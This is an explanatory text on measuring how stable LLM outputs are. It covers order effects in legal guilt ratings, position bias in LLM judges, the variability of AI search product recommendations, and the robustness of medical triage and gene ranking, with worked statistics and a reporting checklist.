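Ratings also depend on which kind of similarity a model applies. In Linhardt and colleagues' title example, most people chose "meow" over "rat" as closer to "cat", but all the models without instruction training chose "rat". Both answers are defensible, because a rat is a similar kind of thing to a cat, while a meow is only related to a cat. Snelder, Huang and Bloem (2026), in *Prompting instruction-tuned LLMs for semantic similarity values*, found that models struggled with this distinction when rating word pairs in Dutch, English and Mandarin. The models' ratings matched people's better when each prompt contained only one pair, which is another reason to put the two orders of a swap test in separate prompts.

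### The order of evidence

Order effects matter more when the items are evidence for a decision. Suppose the odds that a defendant is guilty start at 1 to 1, the incriminating evidence multiplies them by 6, and the exonerating evidence divides them by 3. The odds end at 2 to 1 whichever comes first. If the two pieces of evidence are connected, the effect of each may depend on the other, but the rules of probability still give the same final odds in either order.

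*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had an introduction, a part that suggested guilt and a part that suggested innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read the two parts in one order or the other and rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the runs, on average, the model also had to rate guilt after the first part. Each model produced 720 final ratings at temperature 1. The researchers compared these with 715 ratings from an earlier experiment in which judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people read the same cases.

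| | Ratings per case | Innocence part last | Guilt part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

In every row, the evidence that came last had more influence. Asking for an early rating made the effect larger for both people and the models. With two ratings per case, changing only the order moved GPT-4o's average from below the middle of the scale to above it. This matters for software that asks a model for a preliminary assessment before all the documents have arrived.

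GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive than GPT-4o. Its 0.23-point difference with a single rating is imprecise. Bessis and colleagues assigned the cases at random, and some cases look far more incriminating than others, so a slightly different mix in the two groups could account for part of the difference. But an analysis that adjusted for the cases and combined the one-rating and two-rating runs found a clear order effect in GPT-5.2 as well.

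The researchers also ran both models at temperature 0.2 and found that the average ratings correlated almost perfectly with those at temperature 1. This is weaker support than it seems, because ratings differ so much between cases that the correlation would be high even if the order effect had changed considerably.

The order effect did not disappear when the researchers told the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, while the instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased GPT-5.2's by 0.39.

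Two explanations fit these results. The models may give more weight to whatever is nearest to the question, or they may treat later statements as corrections of earlier ones, as readers of ordinary prose often do. Bessis and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the evidence changes both its sequence and its position in the prompt. Adding filler text to change the position but not the sequence might help to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the result is equally bad for anyone using a model to assess a case.

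In these criminal cases, evidence at the beginning had the least influence. This also complicates the common advice, given in *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, to place crucial information at the beginning of a prompt.

### Whether newer models are better

In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found stronger position effects in newer models than in their predecessors, whereas GPT-5.2's smaller effect might suggest that the problem is fading. The researchers varied whether a model updated its judgement as each piece of evidence arrived or only at the end. In people, this timing influences whether early or late evidence counts for more, but many of the models diverged from the human pattern.

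The two findings are compatible, because a general trend can have exceptions and Bessis and colleagues compared only two models from one company on one set of criminal cases. Some evidence from a different task also suggests strong position effects in recent models. LechMazur (2026) reported on the social network X that models comparing two stories picked the first one 63% of the time on average, and that GPT-5.4 was the most sensitive to position. Mistral Large 3 went against the trend and gave higher ratings to the story in second place.

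Sometimes order makes no measurable difference. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that whether a man or a woman came first had no significant effect on ratings by GPT-4o, Claude or people. This is weak evidence for Claude, because its average on two related sets of ratings was 7.00, the top of the scale, which left almost no room for order to matter. A tester can't infer the size or direction of an order effect from a model's age, so each model needs to be tested on the task in question.

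### Telling position bias from chance

When a model chooses between two items instead of rating them, it may choose the same item after their order is swapped, or it may choose the same position, first or second, which reverses its preference. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models as judges of summaries, with 1,200 swapped pairs each. When the judges had to pick a winner, their preference reversed in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

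A reversal rate of 50% or less can't prove position bias. If a model picks one item with probability $p$ regardless of order, its reversal rate will equal the noise floor for repeated runs, $2p(1-p)$, which peaks at 50% when the items are evenly matched. Chance variation could therefore, in principle, explain all of the 24% but not quite all of the 53%.

The direction of the reversals is more informative. Chance makes "first position twice" and "second position twice" equally likely, each with probability $p(1-p)$. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs in both orders:

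| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same item both times | 64 |
| First position both times | 27 |
| Second position both times | 9 |

Chance would split the 36 reversals about 18 to 18, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{36}/2 = 3$. A count of 27 is three standard deviations above 18, so this model favours the first position. It chose the first position in 118 of its 200 answers, or 59%.

If each pair has a correct answer, an average over both orders can hide the bias completely. A model that always picks the first option is right half the time, but never in both orders of the same pair. *QFrBLiMa* (2026), a test of Quebec French, therefore counts a pair as correct only if the model is right in both orders. Mistral NeMo, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse were right in exactly one order for 79% to 84% of pairs and in both for only 7% to 12%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

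### Running a swap test

1. Write a question in which order carries no meaning, such as "How similar are A and B to each other?" If the items are pieces of evidence, make sure that each can stand alone. A passage that begins "However" or refers back to "this witness" will not survive a swap.
2. Include some pairs that are nearly equal and some with a clear winner. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) asks whether position merely breaks ties or distorts real preferences. If a model's choice reverses even when one item is plainly better, position is doing more than breaking ties.
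3. Add control pairs that should show no preference. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had two countries exchange roles in political scenarios and found that 69% of the main pairs favoured one country. But so did 54% of the control pairs, some of which involved fictional countries, so the 69% on its own greatly overstates the bias.
4. Put each order in a separate prompt and a new conversation. Run both orders equally often for every pair, and alternate them. If the items have labels such as A and B, swap the labels separately from the positions, since a model may favour a letter and not a place.
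5. Decide beforehand whether to allow ties. If the model can call a tie, count ties in both orders separately from ties in only one. A tie in both is a stable answer, while a tie in one is a disagreement.
6. For ratings, average the runs in each order and subtract one average from the other for every pair. Report the mean of these differences with its standard error, and also their average size ignoring the sign, as in the tests with irrelevant text. For choices, count the reversals in each direction.
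7. Compare the reversals, and the average size of the rating differences, with those between repeated runs in the same order.
8. If the test covers many models, temperatures or wordings, choose the main comparison in advance. For the rest, check whether more of them are significant than chance would produce, as Chen and colleagues did.
9. To get a single answer for each pair, average over both orders, as *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) does to correct for position in a study of time perception. Report the reversal rate next to that average. A model that picks the first position every time will otherwise appear to consider every pair a tie.

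## Testing product recommendations and AI search answers

A chatbot asked which headphones to buy usually gives a list of products, and may search the web first. Such questions often have no answer key, but a tester can still ask the same one repeatedly and compare the lists. The tester has to decide what counts as the same list, and depending on that decision, the same set of answers can look almost completely unstable or fairly consistent.

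Companies also pay for tests like this to learn how often AI systems name their brands. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) says the reports they receive are typically based on one batch of queries, sent once.

### What can vary in a search system

A deployed search system adds several steps to the model's calculation, and each can vary. The system may first decide whether to search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%.

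If the system searches, it writes its own queries, often several for one question. The search engine may then return different pages, and the model may use different parts of them. The provider can also send requests to different versions of the model, or test a new feature on some users.

Outsiders see little of this, and even the sources shown beside an answer are only some of those the system found. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Its web search returned an average of 37 pages per question, and the answer cited about three of them. A tester who compares displayed sources is therefore comparing only the pages the system cited.

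### Three ways to compare two lists

Suppose a system answers the headphone question twice:

| Position | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sony | Bose |
| 2 | Bose | Sony |
| 3 | Apple | Sennheiser |

The Jaccard index measures shared items and ignores their order. It divides the number of items that appear in both lists, $S$ and $T$, by the number that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

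When two equally long lists share two thirds of their items, their Jaccard index $J$ is only 0.5, lower than many readers would expect. For such lists, the share of each that reappears in the other is $2J/(1+J)$. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, found an index of about 0.35 for the sources that AI search engines cited on consecutive days, and concluded that roughly 65% of sources changed from one day to the next. If the lists were equally long, only about 48% of each day's sources were missing the next day.

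Rank-one agreement is 1 if both lists have the same first item and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0, because one list starts with Sony and the other with Bose.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to agreement near the top. It looks at the first item of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and calculates the share in common at each depth. In the example these shares are 0, 1 and 2/3. If $A_d$ is the share at depth $d$, then

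$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{d-1} A_d$$

where $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. A lower $p$ concentrates the weight on the top few items.

Because real lists are finite, the tester also has to decide what to assume beyond the last item. One version of RBO assumes that agreement continues at its final level, which gives the example a score of 0.54 when $p$ is 0.7. Schulte and colleagues used $p = 0.9$ and counted everything beyond the shorter list as disagreement, which gives the same example a score of 0.14. With these choices, even two identical lists of five items score 0.41. RBO scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if both the version and $p$ match.

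### Sixty thousand answers

*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) applied all three measures in the largest of these tests. The researchers sent 200 prompts to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity, without logging in. They sent each prompt to each site 50 times as if from Germany and 50 times as if from the United States, which makes $200 \times 3 \times 2 \times 50 = 60{,}000$ responses. They collected the responses over four days in July 2026, usually finishing all 50 runs for a given prompt, site and country within a few minutes.

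The 200 prompts were in English or German and covered facts, health, science, local questions and products. Of these, 100 came from people's real conversations with chatbots, 50 came from an existing benchmark, and the researchers wrote the other 50. A language model extracted the items from each answer and merged different names for the same thing. Two people checked 180 of the extracted lists and found no errors in the first item and errors elsewhere in about 1% of lists.

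| Engine | Jaccard index | RBO | Same first item | Combinations where the first item ever changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 0.73 | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.68 | 66% | 74% |
| Perplexity | 0.57 | 0.67 | 66% | 81% |
| All | 0.60 | 0.69 | 68% | 74% |

Two answers to the same prompt therefore named different first items 32% of the time. This is the baseline rate of disagreement for testing whether a reworded question or a marketing campaign changed the top recommendation.

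The first item can also change while the rest of the list stays much the same. When two answers put different items first, both items appeared in both lists 41% of the time. Even when two lists contained the same items, they started with different ones 8% of the time. A brand can therefore appear in every answer but come first in only some.

RBO varied widely around these averages, and differences between prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variation. Topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. Prompts with objective answers scored about 0.2 higher than subjective ones, but most of the difference in stability between prompts remained unexplained. The researchers' own prompts also scored about 0.13 to 0.15 higher than those from the other two sources, after adjustment for other features. A tester who invents all the questions may therefore overestimate how stable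 a system's answers are for its users.

### How many runs it takes to find the leader

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues define the leader as the item that comes first most often across the 50 runs. They call a leader clear if it comes first at least 40 percentage points more often than the runner-up, and close if the gap is 10 points or less. About seven in ten combinations had a clear leader. Eight runs were nearly always enough to identify a clear leader, but were enough to identify a close one only 51% of the time. With 25 runs, that rose only to 60%.

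These figures make sense for a near tie. Suppose only two items ever come first, one in 55% of runs and the other in 45%. By the normal approximation, a tester would need about 270 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the more frequent item ahead. That would rarely be worth the effort, and reporting both shares is more useful than naming a winner, because a user is almost as likely to see the runner-up on top.

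The figure of eight runs comes from Schulte and colleagues, who recommended at least seven runs a day to estimate how often an engine names a brand and eight to estimate how often it cites a source. They based these numbers on a standard error below 0.10, which they estimated by resampling sets of ten runs. But for a brand that appears in half of the answers, the standard error after seven independent runs is $\sqrt{0.25/7}$, or about 0.19. Seven runs are enough for brands that an engine names almost always or almost never, but too few for those in between.

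### Changing the engine, the country or the day

Answers from two engines would differ somewhat even if the engines were interchangeable, because each engine's own answers vary. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues subtract that variation with what they call the engine penalty. If $\bar s_{AA}$ and $\bar s_{BB}$ are the average similarities between runs of engines A and B, and $\bar s_{AB}$ is the average similarity between a run of A and a run of B, then

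$$P_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar s_{AA} + \bar s_{BB}) - \bar s_{AB}$$

Changing engines altered answers more than rerunning the same engine. The average rank-biased overlap (RBO) was 0.69 within an engine and 0.51 between engines, a difference of 0.18. RBO was higher within an engine in 94% of comparisons. The difference was 0.23 for the prompts with the least settled answers and 0.10 for those with the most settled.

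However, much of the difference a user would see between two engines would also appear between two runs of the same engine. An RBO of 0.51 is 0.49 short of perfect agreement, and rerunning the same engine would produce 0.31 of that shortfall. Someone who compares one answer from ChatGPT with one from Perplexity will therefore greatly overestimate how much the engines themselves differ.

For some prompts, the engines disagreed consistently, which repeated runs of a single engine would not have revealed. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every run. Perplexity named the same three sports every time, none of them Kambala. For 14 of the 200 prompts, one engine put an item first at least 80% of the time while another never listed it.

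The country mattered much less on average, with a penalty of 0.04 or less for each engine. But for about one prompt in six, the penalty exceeded 0.10 on at least one engine, so a tester can't assume that results from one country will hold in another.

Day-to-day changes are also mostly chance variation. Schulte and colleagues compared the sources four engines cited for questions about Swiss consumer markets. Across the four markets, the average overlap (Jaccard index) ranged from 0.34 to 0.42 between consecutive days and from 0.32 to 0.43 between runs less than a day apart. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, found similar overlap in the websites ChatGPT cited, with an index of 0.30 between runs on the same occasion and 0.28 between days.

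Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells such measurements, also prove that one run per day can't separate the two causes. Suppose a site appears in 60% of daily checks. The engine may have considered the site every day and cited it 60% of the time, or it may have dropped the site from consideration on 40% of days and always cited it on the rest. If the dropped days are random, the daily results look the same in both cases, however long the test lasts. Running the check twice a day distinguishes them, because the two runs would always agree in the second case.

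### Do the sources explain the changes?

ChatGPT's answers differ considerably even when they share a search query and cite the same websites, which suggests that retrieval doesn't cause most of the variation. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recorded the search queries that ChatGPT reported and the websites it cited. Two answers with the same query and the same cited websites had an average RBO of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for answers with the same query but different websites and 0.73 for ChatGPT overall. These averages pool different prompts, and the prompts that always lead to the same query may be easier.

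Perplexity provides more evidence that steady sources do not guarantee steady answers. In about three quarters of its combinations of prompt and country, it reported only one search query across all 50 runs, and the websites it showed had an average Jaccard index of 0.85. Yet its answers were no more stable than those of the other engines. Conversely, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved quite different sources even though the answers used similar language.

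These results don't prove that the writing step causes the remaining variation, because two answers can cite the same website but rely on different pages, and the engines don't show all the text they retrieve. The results do mean that a company can't infer from more citations that its product has moved up the list.

### Why exact matching makes answers look unstable

A much-quoted study by the marketing research firm SparkToro seems to have found far less stability. In late 2025, 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, asking for recommendations for things such as chef's knives, headphones and cancer hospitals. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that they ran each prompt 60 to 100 times on each platform, for a total of 2,961 runs. ChatGPT and Google returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time,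 and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time.

Exact matching treats one extra brand the same as a completely different list. Suppose 12 brands each have a 90% chance of appearing in an answer, and another 12 each have a 10% chance, independently of one another. Two answers agree about any one brand with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so they agree about all 24 with probability

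$$0.82^{24} = 0.009$$

Two answers would give identical lists less than 1% of the time. Yet most people would call the lists similar, because two answers would share about 9.8 brands on average, out of about 14.2 that appear in either (a Jaccard index of about 0.7).

The answers that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected show the same effect in real data:

| What has to match | Agreement between two runs |
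|---|---|
| The whole text | Less than 0.1% |
| The same items in the same order | 15% |
| The same items in any order | 20% |
| Average share of items in common (Jaccard) | 60% |
| The first item | 68% |

Some names also recurred often in SparkToro's data. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* notes that some hospitals, agencies and consumer brands appeared in 60% to 90% of answers. When 142 people wrote their own prompts about headphones for a travelling relative, Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 responses, although the prompts shared little wording.

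Exact matching doesn't explain the whole gap, because identical sets of items were 20 times rarer in SparkToro's study than in *Ask Again*. All of SparkToro's prompts asked for recommendations, while many in *Ask Again* had factual answers. The volunteers also used their own settings, so their results mix chance variation with differences between users. Gumshoe, SparkToro's partner in the study, sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, though the main finding is unfavorable to tools that track a brand's rank.

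### An audit of product recommendations

An overlap measure can also make answers look too unstable. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took 117 product questions that people had asked chatbots, and sent each one three times from the Netherlands to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search. The average Jaccard index for the recommended products was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. (An overview appeared in only 134 of the 351 searches.)

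ChatGPT's 0.18 is far below its 0.63 in *Ask Again*. One reason is that the audit counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. If two answers recommend the same four phones, but one adds the maker's name to two of them, the index falls from 1 to $2/6 = 0.33$. The researchers acknowledge that their figures are lower bounds. Another possible reason is that shopping questions have less settled answers, though in *Ask Again* product prompts scored only about 0.07 lower on RBO than factual ones, and that difference could have been due to chance.

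How a system presents its recommendations affects how much these changes matter. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. For 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the system, some of the three runs called a product the best and others did not. A shopper may see a product confidently endorsed when the next run would have listed it as one of several options.

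The audit also tested whether the API could stand in for the website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the API a fraction of a second after the website answered it. For ChatGPT, the sources cited by the API and the website had an average Jaccard index of 0.12, compared with 0.26 between repeated runs of the website, so the difference between the two was larger than the noise floor. The API may have used a different model, since ChatGPT doesn't tell logged-out users which model they are getting, but an outside tester would face the same problem.

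### What web search does to stability

In *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs*, Motger, Franch and colleagues (2025) tested the same four commercial models with web search on and off. Using the same models helps isolate the effect of searching, which comparing a search engine with a chatbot can't do because the models differ as well. In a revised version of the study, they asked each model ten times for 20 apps that could perform a given task, and repeated this for 16 tasks. Web search made the lists less consistent, lowering the average RBO between runs from 0.823 to 0.775.

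Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 0.746 to 0.577, which accounts for nearly 90% of the fall in the average. Scores for the other three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, changed only slightly, and some rose. The overall difference was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that web search makes models less stable in general.

The kind of app mattered more. In a larger test of ten models without web search, the average RBO between runs was 0.91 for music streaming apps, where a few products dominate, and 0.30 for apps that change a phone's fonts. The choice of model again made a large difference, with an average RBO of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.43 between different models.

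Żatuchin (2026), in *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, found a larger difference when Gemini 3.1 Pro searched. He used earlier answers to 54 questions about business software to predict which brands the model would name later. When he told the model to search, it did so in 100 of 162 answers. The mean squared error of the predictions was 0.078 for those answers and 0.021 for the rest. But the model chose when to search, and may have searched for questions whose answers were already harder to predict. Without the instruction, it almost never searched, and the brands it named stayed much the same for seven weeks.

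A model that doesn't search may give stable answers because it keeps recommending products from its training data, including some that are no longer sold. Less stable answers could therefore be worth accepting if turning on search made the recommendations more accurate or current. Motger and colleagues did not test whether search did this.

### What to report

A report should give two shares for each question and engine: how often each item appears and how often it comes first. An entry based on 50 runs might look like this, with invented figures and 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

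| Brand | Appears | Comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Sony | 88% (76–94%) | 42% (29–56%) |
| Bose | 82% (69–90%) | 36% (24–50%) |

The table shows that both brands appear in most answers and that 50 runs can't establish which one leads. "Sony ranks first" would hide that. Readers also need enough detail to interpret the figures:

- **The questions:** their exact wording, who wrote them and how the tester chose them. Results for each question matter more than an average over all of them, because stability differs so much between questions.
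- **The system:** the engine, the date, the country, and whether the tester used the website or the API and was logged in. If the engine reveals whether it searched, that belongs in the report too.
- **The runs:** how many there were and how far apart. A test of change over time needs at least two runs of each question on each date.
- **The lists:** how the tester extracted the items, merged different names and checked the result by hand.
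- **The measure:** its formula, including $p$ and the treatment of unequal lists for RBO. Two empty lists count as perfect agreement in *Ask Again*, but Schulte and colleagues exclude them.
- **Missing answers:** the number of refusals, requests for clarification and technical failures. A failed request is not evidence that the engine left a brand out.
- **The noise floor:** the agreement between repeated runs, next to every comparison of engines, countries, dates or wordings.
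- **The uncertainty of averages:** intervals that allow for variation between dates as well as between questions, if the report claims a change over time. In a simulation by Mehri and colleagues, 95% intervals that ignored differences between dates contained the true value 76% of the time with 25 questions and only 16% with 1,600.
- **Correctness:** a separate check that the products exist, are on sale and meet the user's requirements.

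## Testing medical, scientific and ethical decisions

When people use a model's answers to make medical, scientific or ethical decisions, testers still need repeated runs and controlled edits, but they also need experts to judge which details are irrelevant to the decision and how much harm each wrong answer would do. A shopper loses little if a chatbot recommends different headphones in two runs, but someone having a dangerous asthma attack could die if it tells them to see a doctor tomorrow instead of going to hospital now.

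### Deciding which details are irrelevant

Software that rewords medical questions does not reliably preserve their meaning. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) used software to replace medical terms with supposed synonyms and to rearrange sentences. In one example, "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) became "stethoscope".

Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to medicine on 100 exam questions per condition. The share of valid responses was 98% to 99% with the original questions, about 96% with synonyms substituted and 93% to 95% with sentences rearranged. If each model answered each question once, a fall from 99% to 96% is about 1.4 standard errors. Alkaeed warns in the abstract of dangerous outputs such as incorrect dosages, but none of the study's measures counts them. It is also unclear whether a "valid" response had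 to be correct. The study is therefore weak evidence about harm, especially from current models.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had physicians judge edited patient cases as well as the originals. The physicians and five models, most from 2024, decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, and needed a test or referral. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient's message more emphatic or more hesitant. The study excluded cases where gender matters medically, such as pregnancy. Three physicians judged each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority view of the original case served as the correct answer.

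GPT-4o was right in 91.7% of decisions on the original cases, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. The physicians' figure is somewhat inflated because each physician's vote helped to set the correct answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the messages were more emphatic. But emphasis can make symptoms sound worse, which might change the right advice. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the edit. Averaged over the four edits, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, and the two worst models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, lost 13.0 and 14.2.

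The physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, but this is weak evidence of how stable they are, because the researchers had picked the cases where the physicians' majority hadn't changed. Choosing the cases with one group of physicians and measuring stability with another would be fairer.

### A friend's reassurance and a normal blood test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The service had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The researchers wrote 60 patient descriptions and gave the service 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles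 to getting care, and whether the patient passed on someone's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

For half of the descriptions, the physicians who set the correct answers had accepted either of two neighbouring levels. In these cases, the recommendation shifted in 3.3% of responses without an outside opinion and in 13.3% with one. The researchers ran each version only once, but the 3.3% is a rough estimate of how often recommendations shift by chance, so the opinion seems to have changed about one recommendation in ten. Of the 32 shifts with an opinion, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted, which suggests that few would have done harm. In the clear-cut cases, the opinion had no significant effect.

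Another irrelevant detail, normal blood test results, had a more worrying effect. One description was of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When it contained only symptoms and history, the service displayed a banner with a crisis helpline in all 16 versions. When it also contained the blood test results, the banner never appeared, although normal results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. The recommended level was the same in all 32 responses, so a tester who compared only the levels would have recorded no flips.

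### How the answer format changes the result

The study's best-known finding is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. This figure comes from 64 responses to only four descriptions, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each of these four descriptions to six other models in several formats:

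| Description | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four levels, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | A single letter | 21% |

In free text, the models often told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two of the six models also judged the answers, and scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician reviewed two of these answers and considered that level appropriate and safe. Part of the 50% therefore reflects disagreement about whether same-day care is good enough. The models' advice may also have changed between formats, because they wrote a new answer for each one.

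The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment on a different asthma description, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but never when it had to choose a letter. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) found that multiple choice helped some open models and hurt others. A tester should therefore try both formats and decide beforehand how to score conditional advice. For example, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, scored the advice that applied to the symptoms in the question and ignored advice that depended on other symptoms.

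### Weighing errors by harm

Accuracy can be a poor guide to harm. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots chose the correct level of urgency only 53% of the time. In 763 of their 786 errors, the level they chose was too high, and they under-triaged only 23 of 415 emergencies. Neither accuracy nor the under-triage rate is enough by itself, since a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency.

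One solution is to have experts assign a harm score $L(a, c)$ to recommending action $a$ to a patient who needs care $c$. If an edit changes the recommendation for patient $i$ from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, the total change in harm is

$$H = \sum_i \left[L(a_i', c_i) - L(a_i, c_i)\right]$$

Suppose that an unnecessary hospital visit scores 1, a missed emergency scores 50 and a correct recommendation scores 0. Two edits each change the advice for 20 out of 1,000 patients:

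| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients wrongly sent to hospital | 20 more | 18 fewer |
| Emergencies told to stay at home | No change | 2 more |
| Change in accuracy | −2.0 points | +1.6 points |
| Change in harm | +20 | +82 |

Edit B improves accuracy but does four times as much harm. The weights are debatable, so a report should give the count of each kind of error and the weight at which the conclusion changes. Here, edit B is worse than edit A if a missed emergency is more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

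Most of edit B's harm comes from two patients, and another set of runs might easily contain no such patients, or five. Even if a model misses no emergencies in 300 independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 1%. So it makes sense to use most of the runs for the cases where an error would be most serious.

### Ten identical lists of genes

Researchers also use models to choose which results to follow up. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of genes from a lung cancer dataset. The table showed how much each gene's activity differed between tumour and lymph node samples (the effect size) and how strong the statistical evidence for that difference was. In one task, the models had to choose which 20 of 127 borderline candidate genes were most likely to differ. Riasat ran each prompt ten times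 at temperature 0.

Each model gave nearly identical lists every time it received the same prompt. Riasat then compared the lists from two prompts, one of which told the model to use both effect size and statistical evidence, while the other told it to rank mainly by effect size:

| Model | Jaccard index between prompts | Genes in common, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |
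| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |

Repeating either prompt would not have revealed these differences. Ten runs at temperature 0 nearly repeat the same calculation, so they provide hardly more information about other wordings than a single run does. They do help in interpreting the comparison, because answers to the same prompt varied so little that chance can't explain why Gemini replaced 17 of its 20 genes.

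Riasat presents these results as sensitivity to wording but acknowledges that the change in emphasis may also have changed the task. It clearly did, because the second prompt gives a different ranking rule. A model that follows instructions should often change its list when the rule changes, so Gemini's new list may have been right and Claude's unchanged list wrong. In another ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. If it also invented names here, the perfect agreement between its lists is worthless. A better test of wording would compare the prompt that specified both effect size and statistical evidence with another of Riasat's prompts that is almost identical to it.

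The study has stronger evidence that a model can be consistently wrong. One prompt asked for every gene whose adjusted p-value, a measure of statistical evidence, was between 0.05 and 0.10. Filtering the table finds 35. Gemini's list contained all 35, but its Jaccard index with the correct list (the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either) was only 0.28. Since $35/127 = 0.28$, Gemini had apparently returned all 127 borderline genes. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* similarly reports that nearly eliminating random sampling made a model's medical advice more reproducible, but the model still underestimated how urgently patients with warning signs needed care.

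### Opinions and alignment evaluations

Opinion questions have no answer key, so a tester can measure only whether a model gives the same opinion each time. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 such questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to the wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent but disagreed with the other models more often, which is not a fault in itself.

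Alhetelah and Ahmad suggest that training methods and reasoning design matter more than model size, but their five models differ in all three, so comparing them can't show which matters most. A model that always answered "Neither" would be perfectly stable, so a report should also include how often each model gave each answer.

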